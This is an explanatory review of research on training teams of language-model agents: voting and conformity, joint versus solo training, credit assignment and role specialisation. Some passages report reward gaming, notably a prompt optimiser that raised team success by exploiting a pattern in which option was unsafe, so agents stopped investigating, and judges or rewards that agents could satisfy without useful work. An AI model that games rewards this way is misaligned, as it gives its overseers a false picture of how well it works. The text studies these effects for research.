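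If the three peers always make the same mistakes, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one peer's answer. The first factor shrinks from 12.7 to 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. The peers' answer then has only a 37% chance of being right, so the agent that was 80% sure should now keep its own.

The same distinction determines what a team gains from voting. A majority of three independent agents, each 70% accurate, is right with probability

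0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

If three agents are each right 70% of the time and always give identical answers, their majority vote is also right 70% of the time. Copies of one model can fall anywhere between this case and fully independent errors. In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored 74.8% alone on CommonsenseQA, and three copies voting without debate scored 75.6%. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have scored at least 84%. Llama scored 57% alone and 63% with three copies voting, which suggests that its copies shared fewer of their mistakes, although the margin of error is wide.

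Debate can make agents' answers less independent. Once agents have read and adopted each other's answers, ten matching votes may reflect one agent's early mistake. Agents can avoid this by voting before the debate, but they then lose any corrections it would have produced.

A reasonable agent would also consider the quality of its peers' arguments. Llama did this when the arguments came in a user's message: weak ones cut switching by more than half. When they came as tool output, it switched on 99.75% of questions when the arguments were weak and 98% when they were strong. High prior trust in tools might explain some of this, but Llama treated nearly nonsensical reasoning as if it were as good as a persuasive case.

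Training agents simply to resist their peers would be a mistake, because a penalty on every changed answer would discourage corrections as well as errors. In debates on GSM-Hard, Qwen agents fixed 18.8% of their wrong answers between rounds and abandoned 6.9% of their correct ones. Agents should be rewarded for resisting a majority only when the majority is wrong.

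## What does joint training change when the agents share a goal?

A developer who wants to reward agents for resisting a majority only when the majority is wrong needs to know during training which answers are right. Several joint-training methods get this information from a verifier or a test. Teams trained with these methods usually perform much better than the untrained models they started from, but they less consistently outperform copies of a model trained alone. The advantage of joint training is clearest when agents reply to each other over several turns, though even then a model trained alone can often match the team if it is allowed a longer answer.

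### Learning from debates

MAPoRL, the method of Park and colleagues, trains agents on their own debates. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The agents debate a question, answering separately and then revising.
2. A verifier estimates how likely each response is to be correct. It scores the responses from every turn, not just the last.
3. Each response earns a reward based on its own score and on the scores of later responses that it could have influenced.
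4. Every agent updates its weights using the rewards for its own responses, and the updated team debates new questions.

The reward in step 3 discounts later scores by a factor γ for each turn of delay. In simplified form, the reward for a first answer in a two-turn debate is

reward = own score + γ × average score of the second-turn responses

Suppose γ is 0.5 and one agent could open the debate in either of two ways. The scores here are invented.

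| First answer | Own score | Average score on turn 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete, but with a useful idea | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.80 |
| More polished, but misleading | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 |

The incomplete answer earns more than the misleading one because it helps the team, although the misleading one would earn more if each answer were rewarded on its own. The misleading answer would also earn more if the discount γ were below 0.4. On the last turn, a response with a score of 0.9 earns 0.9 because no turns follow.

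The reward doesn't measure whether either of the other two agents used the first answer. If they would have solved the problem without it, the agent that gave it still gets credit for their success, which is a version of the credit assignment problem.

The updates use a multi-agent form of PPO, in which the second network predicts the expected reward from the discussion so far. PPO also limits how much a single update can change the policy. Each agent has its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. Since all the adapters change, each agent in effect has new partners in the next debates.

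Park and colleagues also tried adding incentives for following a correct majority, resisting a wrong one and persuading other agents. The balance between the first two is important. Suppose an agent disagrees with the majority, and thinks the majority is right with probability q and that it is itself right otherwise. If following a correct majority earns a bonus F and resisting a wrong one earns a bonus R, following has the higher expected bonus when

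q > R / (F + R)

With equal bonuses, the agent maximizes its expected bonus by following the majority whenever the majority is more likely to be right than the agent is, which is also the best policy for accuracy. With no bonus for resisting, its best policy is always to follow, so it would learn to conform. If the bonus for resisting (R) is twice the bonus for following (F), its best policy is to hold out until it is 67% sure that the majority is right, so it will sometimes keep an answer that is probably wrong. The ordinary correctness reward would reduce these effects but not remove them. A bonus for persuasion carries a similar risk unless the agent receives it only when the other agents end up with the right answer.

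(The labels on the differences in the paper's incentive tables appear to be swapped. Anyone using them should recompute the differences from the rates at which agents changed their answers.)

### What the debating agents learned

The language-model experiments used models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, and from ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult questions about whether a statement follows from a passage.

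Training barely changed how well the agents answered alone. Solo accuracy was 60.9% before training, and 60.4% and 61.1% in the two measurements after it, so any gains in debate did not come from better first answers.

They also did better on a type of question they hadn't trained on. After training on ANLI, a team reached 72.0% on GSM8K by the third turn, compared with 64.0% for untrained agents. ANLI doesn't teach arithmetic, so the agents must have learned something more general. They may have become better at telling a sound argument from a weak one, a skill that agents lacked in the conformity experiments.

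However, the agents may have improved simply by learning to adopt the answer with the highest verifier score, since the prompts showed them the scores. This would work on any subject the verifier could judge, but not in a team without a verifier. Hiding the scores during testing would help separate the two explanations, as would comparing the team with a short program that always picks the top-scoring answer.

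Imitation uses the same debates but takes less compute. A developer selects the discussions that went well and trains the agents to reproduce them, much as a model learns from examples of good answers before RLHF. When Park and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points.

One possible reason is that an agent that changes its mind in a successful debate usually moves to the right answer, so imitating such debates teaches it to change its mind without showing when that would be a mistake. Reinforcement learning also uses the debates that went badly and makes the responses in them less likely. The result doesn't rule out imitation in general, since other ways of choosing examples might work better.

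### One score for the whole team

Liu and colleagues proposed a simpler method, multi-agent group-relative policy optimisation (MAGRPO). GRPO trains one model by comparing several attempts at the same task, and MAGRPO extends it to a team. MAGRPO doesn't score individual agents or train a network to predict rewards.

For each task, the team makes several joint attempts. In each one, every agent writes a response to its own prompt, and the combined result gets one score. If the task has several turns, the scores from the current turn onward add up to a return. As in GRPO, the advantage of an attempt is its return minus the average return of the group of attempts. Every agent uses the same advantage, so if an attempt does better than average despite a poor response from one agent, training reinforces that response too.

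Liu and colleagues chose this approach because a prediction network that sees the whole team scales poorly to the enormous number of things that language models can write. In later work on preference learning, they add that such a network takes a lot of compute to train and can pass errors in a learned reward on to the agents. MAGRPO does without this network but has to sample more, because it needs several complete attempts by the team at every task. It also omits the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, so that the agents can move further from their original behaviour.

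*Stronger-MAS* identified the problem that attempts in a group may contain different conversations after the first turn. An ordinary second turn can then look good compared with the group average because it follows a promising first turn.

One experiment used two agents built on Qwen3 1.7B. In one task, one agent wrote a short summary of a Reddit post and the other wrote a detailed one, without seeing each other's work. In another, the agents wrote different parts of a paper's introduction from its abstract. The reward combined three simple measures: whether the two texts had suitable lengths, how much vocabulary they shared, and how many transition words they used. The table shows the total reward, scaled from 0 to 100.

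| Method | Summaries | Introductions |
|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | 36.7 | 44.9 |
| Two untrained agents, writing in parallel | 23.2 | 59.6 |
| Two untrained agents, one after the other | 21.7 | 87.7 |
| Two untrained agents, one round of discussion | 22.3 | 76.6 |
| Two agents trained with MAGRPO, in parallel | 94.5 | 93.1 |

On the summaries, most of the improvement came from the length measure, which rose from 25.9% for the untrained parallel pair to 98.7% after joint training. The agents learned to write texts of matching proportions without communicating, which is a small example of a shared convention. But each agent could follow this convention by learning a suitable length for its own text, so training the two separately with target lengths might have worked as well.

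On the introductions, two untrained agents writing in sequence came within 6 points of the trained pair. They took 4.3 seconds and the trained pair took 2.1, but the untrained parallel pair also took 2.1. Training therefore let the agents write in parallel without losing quality, as measured by this reward. Counting transition words is a weak test of whether an article makes sense, and the experiment used the same measures for training and evaluation.

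### The missing comparison

Park and colleagues claim that training one model alone is not enough for effective collaboration. Their direct evidence is the toy game, where collaborating can be worthwhile with a partner that adapts even when it isn't with a frozen one. The paper and its appendices report no language model that learned to debate with frozen partners. In the language-model experiments, the comparison with untrained teams shows that training helped, but not that the agents had to learn together.

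A suitable control would keep the same questions, verifier and reward but update only one of the debaters. The researchers could then copy that agent into every position and compare the copies with a jointly trained team given the same total amount of training. If the copies did as well, practice at using other agents' answers would be enough, whether or not those agents were learning. If they did worse, that would be good evidence that it matters whether the agents adapt to each other. Another control could train a model on single answers and then put copies of it into a debate, to test whether agents need to practise debating.

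*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the first of these controls. In its system, FlowRight, one agent designs a workflow, a plan that divides a task among other agents and tools, and other agents carry it out. The tasks combine several questions from existing datasets on documents, slides, charts, code, maths and finance, which makes them harder for one agent to handle. The researchers trained either one role or several, using the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model.

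| What they trained | Average accuracy | Gain over untrained workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.09% | |
| One role | 34.92% | +2.83 |
| The agent that designs the workflow and an agent that carries it out | 35.15% | +3.06 |
| An agent and its own skill, such as inventing a missing tool | 36.15% | +4.06 |
| Several agents together | 37.12% | +5.03 |

Training several agents produced the largest gain, and some of it carried over to datasets the agents hadn't trained on (+4.20 points). This supports joint training, but training more agents also lets more of the system improve, which would often help even if the agents learned at different times. Training the same roles in turn, with the others frozen each time, would show whether learning simultaneously helps. Training the designer with an agent that carries out its plans gained only 0.23 points more than training one role, so learning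 together didn't always add much.

Dividing the work helped more than training did. One untrained agent with the same tools and skills scored 20.70%, over 11 points below the untrained workflow. Guo and colleagues gave the single agent the same computing budget when it ran, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the workflow's advantage. But they didn't train that agent with reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how a team would compare with a well-trained model working alone.

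### Joint training against solo training

The most direct comparison comes from Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on maths and programming problems. The reward was 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, and every agent in the team received it. They tested three ways of organising a team:

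- In the retry team, a generator writes a solution and an evaluator decides whether to accept it or send it back. On the maths problems, the generator has up to three turns.
- In the voting team, three agents solve the problem separately, and an aggregator writes the final answer after reading theirs.
- In the planning team, one agent suggests a plan, three workers write solutions, and another agent combines them.

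For comparison, Zeng and colleagues trained one model to answer alone and then copied it into every role of each team. This is close to the control missing from Park and colleagues' debate study, although Zeng's teams don't debate. In the jointly trained teams, each type of role has its own weights, so the three voters share one set and the three workers share another. The table shows accuracy on 1,412 maths problems.

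| Model size and team | Untrained | Jointly trained | Copies of a solo-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, retry | 11.3% | 39.5% | 32.8% |
| 0.6B, voting | 11.7% | 28.5% | 32.1% |
| 0.6B, planning | 13.0% | 36.0% | 37.7% |
| 1.7B, retry | 28.7% | 57.6% | 48.4% |
| 1.7B, voting | 31.2% | 50.9% | 50.2% |
| 1.7B, planning | 32.1% | 55.5% | 58.5% |
| 4B, retry | 48.2% | 75.2% | 71.9% |
| 4B, voting | 53.0% | 68.1% | 71.0% |
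| 4B, planning | 54.8% | 67.9% | 76.1% |

Joint training beat the copies only in the retry team, where the agents respond to each other over several turns. In the voting and planning teams, the copies matched or beat the jointly trained agents at every size. Every team improved greatly on its untrained version, so comparing only the first two columns would have made joint training look consistently successful.

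The difference would be even smaller for a developer who can choose the arrangement. At 1.7 billion parameters, the best jointly trained team scored 57.6%, while solo-trained copies in a planning team scored 58.5%. At 4 billion, the scores were 75.2% and 76.1%. Zeng and colleagues treat differences of less than about 2 points as ties. The scores for the smallest models, 39.5% with joint training and 37.7% with solo training, are also within that margin.

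On the programming problems, the jointly trained retry team beat copies of the solo-trained model at 0.6 billion parameters (15.3% to 11.3%) and at 1.7 billion (22.7% to 19.6%). At 4 billion, the copies won, 39.3% to 30.3%. A version of the team with shared weights scored 38.1%, still below the copies. The solo-trained 4-billion model scored 33.3% when answering once, so working in a team raised its score by 6 points, though it had never trained for one. This is hard to reconcile with the general claim that training in isolation fails.

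### How the retry team gained its advantage

Training taught the evaluator in the retry team mainly to reject unfinished solutions, not to find mistakes. Each response to a maths problem could have at most 5,120 tokens, and many solutions were cut off at that limit. In one late check of the 1.7-billion-parameter team, the evaluator rejected 683 of the 756 wrong attempts that had been cut off, but only 2 of the 99 wrong attempts that were finished.

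A fixed rule that sends back every unfinished attempt did about as well as the trained evaluator in the two larger teams. In the team with the smallest models, the trained evaluator did better than the rule, but its comments often stated the answer, so it was acting partly as a second solver.

The generator adapted to the retries by learning a role that makes sense only as part of a team. It finished its first attempt mainly when the answer was likely to be right, and otherwise continued on the next turn. In the 4-billion-parameter team, its first-attempt accuracy fell from 47% before training to 40% near the end, compared with 64% for the solo-trained model at that stage, but the team's final accuracy was 75%.

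The team may have needed that role mainly because of the length limit. Three turns allow up to 15,360 tokens, so Zeng and colleagues also let the solo-trained model use that many in one response.

| Maths problems, accuracy and average tokens used | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained retry team | 39.5% (14,100) | 57.6% (7,500) | 75.2% (7,600) |
| Solo-trained model, one normal response | 31.4% (3,500) | 49.9% (3,300) | 66.6% (2,900) |
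| Solo-trained model, up to three turns if cut off | 33.3% (4,000) | 55.9% (4,100) | 73.3% (3,400) |
| Solo-trained model, one long response | 34.6% (3,900) | 56.4% (4,100) | 76.3% (3,600) |
| Solo-trained model, most common of three answers | 36.9% (10,500) | 57.8% (10,000) | 74.0% (8,800) |

At 4 billion parameters, one long response from a single model was about as accurate as the team and used less than half as many tokens. The same was nearly true at 1.7 billion. The team of the smallest models was clearly more accurate than the long response, but it used more than three times as many tokens. Joint training therefore offers little on these problems if the model is large enough and the developer can raise the length limit.

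Joint training also used more resources than solo training. Both followed the same settings and nominal number of steps, but a team writes several responses for each problem. Near its best point, the 1.7-billion-parameter voting team generated about 10,000 tokens per attempt, roughly three times as many as the solo-trained model, so joint training had more material to learn from at each step. A shortage of training data is therefore unlikely to explain the voting and planning teams' losses, but the extra data could help explain the retry team's wins.

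Zeng and colleagues trained each version only once, used one family of small models and gave the agents no tools. They also chose the best checkpoint from each training run using the same problems they reported accuracy on, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any difference of a few points.

### What parallel agents learn

In the voting team, the aggregator could in theory read three solutions and work out which was correct. After training, the 1.7-billion-parameter team scored only 0.5 points more than a plain vote over the same solutions. In the 21 cases where one agent was right and the other two gave the same wrong answer, the aggregator chose the correct answer 4 times.

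Training also made the aggregator follow two-to-one majorities more often. This would count as conformity in the debate experiments, but here the reward was for correctness, not approval. Majorities were right often enough that siding with them earned more reward on average. A verifier's reward therefore trains an agent to side with a correct minority only if the agent can tell when the majority is wrong and such cases come up often enough in training to affect the reward.

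Individually, the voters ended up less accurate than a model trained alone. This may be partly because the team reward reinforces an agent's wrong solution whenever the other agents still get the final answer right. But the voters also lagged when Zeng and colleagues scored each on its own answer, so the team reward isn't the whole explanation.

### Shared weights and separate weights

Sharing one set of weights across all roles lets the model learn from everything the team writes, but it did worse than separate weights in most of these comparisons. From the smallest model to the largest, the maths retry teams scored 29.5%, 50.5% and 65.8% with shared weights, and 39.5%, 57.6% and 75.2% with separate weights.

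Part of the problem was that the training formula averaged the training signal over the tokens in each response, so every response counted equally whatever its length. If a solution has 3,000 tokens and an aggregator's verdict has 30, each token of the verdict counts 100 times as much as a token of the solution. As a result, the aggregator had too much influence on the shared weights, and the agents that solved the problems learned slowly.

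Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation in the 1.7-billion-parameter voting team by giving longer responses more weight. The team then reached 90% of the gain used for comparison after 136 training steps, down from 281. Its final result was about as good as with separate weights, so some of the apparent disadvantage of sharing weights came from how the researchers had balanced the roles.

When the agents had separate weights, the problem was instead that scores fell after peaking. The voting team with 1.7 billion parameters peaked at 50.9% after 190 steps and fell to 40.7% by step 300. The 4-billion-parameter team fell from 68.1% to 54.9%. Models trained alone stayed close to their best scores.

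The three voters shared one adapter, which the software updated three times per training step, once for each voter's responses. Combining these into one update delayed the decline. The team improved past its earlier peak and finished above a single response from the solo-trained model. The voting results in the main comparison may therefore understate what joint training can do with better settings. The shared-weight team also began to decline once its solving agents had more influence, so sharing weights didn't prevent the problem.

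### Larger gains on planning tasks

*Stronger-MAS* reports a much larger advantage for joint training. Its method, AT-GRPO, compares each response only with others from the same agent and turn, which avoids averaging over different conversations. On planning problems such as pathfinding and Sudoku, jointly trained teams scored between 96.0% and 99.5%, compared with 14% to 47% for single-agent reinforcement learning. Average gains were smaller on coding (3.87% to 7.62%) and maths (9.0% to 17.93%).

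The planning comparison changes both the training and the arrangement of the agents. If a team can check and correct a proposed path, for instance, some of the improvement could come from the extra turns. Researchers can measure that contribution by putting copies of the solo-trained model into the same team, as Zeng and colleagues did.

Both sets of results could be right. One model with enough space can carry out all the steps of a maths problem that a team would divide. In a planning task, however, an agent may need to react to what its partner or the environment has just done, and training on single answers gives it no practice at this. The retry team's results fit this explanation, since it was the only team whose agents revised their work in response to each other, and the only one in which joint training beat the copies on the maths problems.

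## How can each agent be rewarded for its own part in a team's result?

In most of the jointly trained teams described so far, every agent received the same score. That score measures how well the team did, but not how much each agent contributed. Working out each agent's contribution is called credit assignment, and it is hardest when one agent's work makes only a small difference to the result.

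### What a shared score hides

Suppose a team passes its tests in 90% of runs when its second agent does its part, and in 80% of runs when that agent does nothing. After n runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference between the two pass rates is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / n + 0.8 × 0.2 / n) = 0.5 / √n

With 25 runs of each kind, the standard error is 0.10, the same size as the gap, so chance could easily hide the gap. It takes 100 runs of each kind to reduce the standard error to 0.05, which makes the gap two standard errors.

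Reinforcement learning updates the agents after far fewer runs than that. If it compares one run in which an agent works with one in which it idles, both runs have the same result 74% of the time, only the working agent's run passes 18% of the time, and only the idle agent's run passes 8% of the time. When the results differ, the update therefore favours idleness in about three cases out of ten. In those cases, it rewards the idle agent for its partner's success and penalises the working agent for a failure elsewhere.

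These errors average out over many runs, because working still has the higher expected score. In this example, a shared score slows learning but doesn't teach the agents the wrong behavior. It does more harm if one agent can do the whole job alone, because the other then gains nothing by contributing. It also does more harm if an agent loses something by working that it would keep by idling.

### Predicting what would have happened

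Researchers worked on this problem long before language models. One early approach, the difference reward, gives each agent the team's score minus the score the team would have had if that agent had taken a default action. In the example above, an agent that does its part earns 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 on average, and an idle agent earns 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

Nobody sees what the team's result would have been if an agent had acted differently. A centralised critic, a network that makes predictions for the whole team, can estimate this. The agents need it only during training, and MAGRPO does without one. COMA, a method from 2018, used such a critic to compare an agent's action with the average of the actions it could have taken. That is practical when an agent has a short list of moves, but a language model's action is a whole message, and there are too many possible messages to list.

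One advantage of agents that communicate in text is that a developer can often return to an earlier point in a task and try something else. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) use this in a method called C3, described in *The Trace Is the State*. It returns to the point where an agent wrote a message, samples alternative messages from the same agent, and lets the rest of the team finish the task several times with each one. A message's credit is its average score minus the average score of the alternatives.

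In the C3 experiment, one agent planned the solution to a maths problem and another carried it out. C3 sampled two plans per problem and four solutions per plan. If the first plan leads to the right answer three times out of four and the second only once, the first gets a credit of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and the second gets −0.5. This takes 10 messages (two plans and eight solutions), whereas eight separate runs would take 16.

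To check the credits, the researchers ran each message another 16 times. C3's ranking of the messages, based on four runs each, had a correlation of 0.69 with the ranking from these extra runs, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. Even the rankings from two sets of 16 runs had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the practical limit. The researchers then used each kind of credit to train a team of 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agents, with five training runs per method.

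| Source of credit | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Centralised critic (MAPPO) | 69.3% |
| One shared score (MAGRPO) | 74.5% |
| Re-running with other messages (C3) | 82.8% |

Training with the shared score worked better than training with the critic, so individual credit helps only if it is accurate. The size of C3's lead may also depend on the limit of 512 tokens per response. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and one training run per method, C3 improved on the starting model by an average of 2.26 points across four benchmarks, compared with 1.17 for the critic. MAGRPO became unstable late in its run.

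Credit is harder to assign in longer chains of agents. When Chen, Sun and colleagues split the runs for each message in half and compared the two rankings, the correlation for the first message was 0.64 in a two-agent chain and 0.01 in a ten-agent chain. The first agent's message made so little difference in the longer chain that there was almost nothing to rank. Longer chains also use up a fixed budget of runs quickly. Eight runs, for example, aren't enough to test two alternatives for each of five messages.

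C3 also requires a complete record of everything that affects the later agents. To try a different message in the Jinja2 case, a developer would have to restore both agents' copies of the code to their state when the message was sent. If the agents were using a live website that had since changed, the comparison would be unreliable.

### Removing an agent

Another option, which takes less computation, is to remove an agent and see how well the others do without it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains pairs in which a Thinker reasons about a maths problem and a Solver writes the answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's score when it answers alone. If the Solver would have been right anyway, the Thinker gets no credit. This method doesn't work for the Solver, since removing it leaves no answer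 to score, so the Solver needs a separate reward.

The gains over a shared score were small and uneven. With GRPO, accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH500 rose by 1.0 to 2.2 points for four models. On AMC23, which has only 40 problems, it rose by 15 points (six answers) for one model and fell by 12.5 points (five answers) for another. With a different training algorithm, GSPO, the method was less accurate than the shared score on MATH500 in two of three comparisons. The method also used extra computation to score the Solver alone.

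The paper's theory suggests why the gains were limited. Subtracting the Solver's solo score changes how noisy the Thinker's updates are, but not their average direction. The proof compares this with subtracting nothing, but GRPO already subtracts the group's average score, which removes some of the same noise.

Li and colleagues also let the agents rate themselves and each other. The ratings adjust each agent's reward by at most 0.2, while the verifier gives +1 or −1, so the ratings can't make the reward for a wrong answer positive. They could still matter a great deal on hard problems, because when every attempt in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only by the ratings, and the agents learn from the ratings alone. This method also had mixed results.

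### Rewarding useful messages

A developer can reward a message for the information it gives the other agents, without waiting for the team's result. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of this method CoSIR. The training task has four options, such as places to hold an event, each rated −1, 0 or +1 on five attributes. The team has to find the option with the highest total, but each of the two to four agents sees only some of the ratings.

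A program counts the complete tables that fit what an agent has seen and been told, and uses the counts to calculate how likely each option is to be the best. The agent's surprisal is −log₂ of the probability calculated for the correct option, and the team's surprisal is the sum over all the agents. The reward for a message is the amount by which it lowers the team's surprisal.

For example, suppose only agent 1 knows option A's safety rating, and sharing it would raise the probability that each of its two partners assigns to the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2. Each partner's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, so the message earns 2 bits in total. Repeating the rating later earns nothing. A request earns the reduction that a truthful answer would produce, whether or not anyone answers.

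Other rules make the reward harder to exploit. An agent earns credit for a rating only if the rating is correct and the agent had evidence for it, so a lucky guess earns nothing and an invented rating incurs a penalty. Each statement slightly reduces the reward, which discourages agents from reciting everything they know. CoSIR doesn't penalise agents for sharing true information that is temporarily misleading, such as a single poor rating for the best option.

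The program calculates what a perfect listener would learn from a message, so an agent could earn full credit for sharing information that its partners ignore. For this reason, CoSIR also asks each agent for a private answer. It rewards the agent for choosing a well-supported option and for adding up the ratings correctly. The reward for the choice is the probability that the option is right, given what the agent knows. An agent whose evidence makes A 70% likely earns 0.7 for choosing A, even if the answer turns out to be B. Unlike a reward for matching the group, this rewards agents for following the evidence.

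The researchers trained three small models by having each one play every agent in the team. For comparison, they trained the same models in the same environment, rewarding only the team's final result. The table shows average scores on seven collaboration tasks that the models had not trained on.

| Model | Before training | Trained on final result | Trained with CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
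| Qwen3 4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

CoSIR raised all three models' scores on every task, which is encouraging given how artificial the training game is. Some gains were tiny, and the comparison changes several rewards at once, so it can't show which ones mattered. Qwen3 8B improved most, from 64.2% to 75.0%, on a task where agents must pool private facts, much as they do in training. On the puzzles from *The Collaboration Tax*, the same model rose from 35.5% to 38.8%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs.

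On BenchForm, a test of whether agents keep their answers under pressure from peers, the gains were 0.6 to 3.3 points. TalkHier, a method that organises the discussion without any training, did better with all three models. Learning to share information doesn't seem to protect an agent much against conformity.

Similarly, across three of the tasks, the share of conversations in which agents ignored a partner's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%, but the share in which someone withheld information stayed at about 18.6%. The same rewards would be hard to use for ordinary work, because a software project has no complete table from which to calculate a message's value.

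### When nobody can see the effort

Economists call it moral hazard when someone's effort is burdensome, hidden and mainly useful to others. Malenfant (2026) built a game around this problem in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Each agent must choose among options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only another agent can find out which. To find out, that agent must pay a fee and give up an easy reward for its own work. It can then post an anonymous warning, so nobody knows who made the effort.

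In one version, with two agents, the easy reward is worth 0.35, the fee is 0.10 and the team's success is worth 1.0 in total. Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour so that the team succeeds if the agent investigates and fails if it doesn't. Investigating is clearly worthwhile for the team, but an agent that receives a share α of the team's reward gains from it only if

α × 1.0 > 0.35 + 0.10

An agent with a 40% share therefore loses 0.05 by investigating, and one with a 50% share gains 0.05.

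Some models followed this calculation closely. GPT-5.6 Sol went from never investigating just below the break-even share to always investigating just above it, and Nemotron-3 Ultra went from investigating in 0 of 405 decisions to 404 of 405. But Claude Opus 4.8 investigated in 46.3% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, and Claude Fable 5 in 97.9%, although both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In their stated reasons, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting the other agent.

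These models had no training on the game. Reinforcement learning on an agent's own share would favour the selfish choice below the break-even point, and might weaken whatever made Opus and Fable investigate. A difference reward avoids this because it gives the agent the full 1.0 that its effort adds. If both agents' efforts are necessary, the two rewards add up to more than the team earned. This is not a problem in training, because the rewards are scores rather than wages that someone has to pay.

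A high team score doesn't show that any agent made the effort to investigate. Malenfant used GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts to raise a score, on Muse Spark 1.1. The team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate of investigating fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the original game, the unsafe option was always the one that looked most valuable, and the new prompt exploited that pattern, which was efficient as long as the pattern held. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

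His alternative, CREDIT, optimises prompts on pairs of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, so agents can't identify the unsafe option by appearance. It gives credit for investigating only if the result is better than in a replay without the investigation. Agents with the resulting prompts kept investigating when the pattern changed. The smaller open models still had trouble acting on the warnings they received, the same problem that CoSIR's private answers are meant to solve.

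### How agents take on different roles

Teams often need their agents to do different things, and this is harder to learn if the agents share weights. Suppose two agents see similar situations, and the team would do best if one cleaned and the other gathered food. Updates from the first agent make cleaning more likely and updates from the second make it less likely, so they partly cancel because they change the same weights.

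*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) tested this in three games. In Cleanup, seven agents eat apples that grow only if someone keeps a river clean. In Overcooked, two cooks make and deliver soup. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from patches that die if picked bare. The agents chose from the actions possible at that moment, such as "clean dirt", and ordinary software carried out the moves. The table compares agents that shared one adapter with agents that each had their own, all built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

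| Game | Untrained | Shared adapter | Private adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup (apples) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 93.25 |
| Overcooked (deliveries) | 0.20 | 2.25 | 6.80 |
| Commons Harvest (apples) | 76.63 | 90.44 | 95.68 |

Private adapters made a big difference in Cleanup, where three agents became cleaners that ate nothing, three mostly ate, and one barely moved. They made little difference in Commons Harvest, where the agents can all behave alike. Each column comes from a single training run, so only the large gaps are convincing. Private adapters weren't enough by themselves, because all seven agents ate apples when they had to write out their actions instead of choosing from the menu.

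Every agent in these experiments received the same team score. The cleaners learned a job that earned them no apples of their own, so a shared score can produce specialists if the agents are free to learn different behaviors and the team needs them to do so.

The agents didn't learn to cooperate when the task didn't require it. In the Overcooked kitchen in the table, each cook could reach everything needed to make soup. The cooks never handed each other anything, and one of them chose to wait 72% of the time. In another kitchen, where neither cook could finish a soup alone, the trained pair made 7.57 deliveries, while either agent on its own made none. Mao and Perrault conclude that cooperation depended on the incentives in each game, and that a rising reward doesn't show that agents are working together.

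The waiting cook may have been more useful than it looked. Working alone, one cook delivered four soups and the other two, but together they averaged more than six. A difference reward would therefore give both cooks some credit. The test isn't conclusive, because the agents had never trained alone and may have performed poorly without a partner.

In Commons Harvest, behaviour changed more than the reward suggested. In a separate evaluation, training raised the number of apples from 77 to 98. Untrained agents had destroyed all six patches by about step 200, while trained agents still had two or three at the end of 400 steps. About two agents picked apples while the rest held back.

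### Lead agents and their helpers

In many practical systems, a lead agent calls on helpers as needed, perhaps once for an easy question and six times for a hard one. The number of training examples from helpers therefore varies between attempts, while the lead produces one per attempt. M-GRPO, the method in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, sets a target number of helper examples per attempt, in this case eight. It copies some at random if there are too few and drops some if there are too many.

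The helper's reward combines three parts:

0.1 × correct format + 0.4 × lead's answer is correct + 0.5 × quality of the helper's work

Another language model judges the quality. A helper that does an excellent search, rated 0.9, earns 0.1 + 0 + 0.45 = 0.55 if the lead gets the answer wrong. A helper that does a poor search, rated 0.2, earns 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.60 if the lead gets the answer right anyway. Giving more weight to quality would stop the poor search from earning more, but would also encourage the helper to please the judge in ways that don't help the lead. The paper describes the balance as crucial, although its experiments don't compare different weights.

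The researchers made a comparison that the debate experiments lacked. Using Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters, they trained either both agents or only the lead, with the helper frozen. Training both gave better results on three web research benchmarks, and both versions earned more reward in training than a single agent. The lead and helper may have adapted to each other, or the helper may just have become better at searching. As with FlowRight, training the roles in turn would help distinguish these explanations.

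The best-documented commercial system, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trains only the lead agent and keeps its helpers frozen. As the Prompt Engineering Guide, a tutorial site, explains, this avoids having to decide which helpers deserve credit for a correct answer. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report on the model, introduced the method as parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL). The lead agent learns when to create helpers and what to assign them, but because the helpers don't learn, this is not joint training. According to Kimi's launch announcement, the model can direct up to 100 helpers over as many as 1,500 steps.

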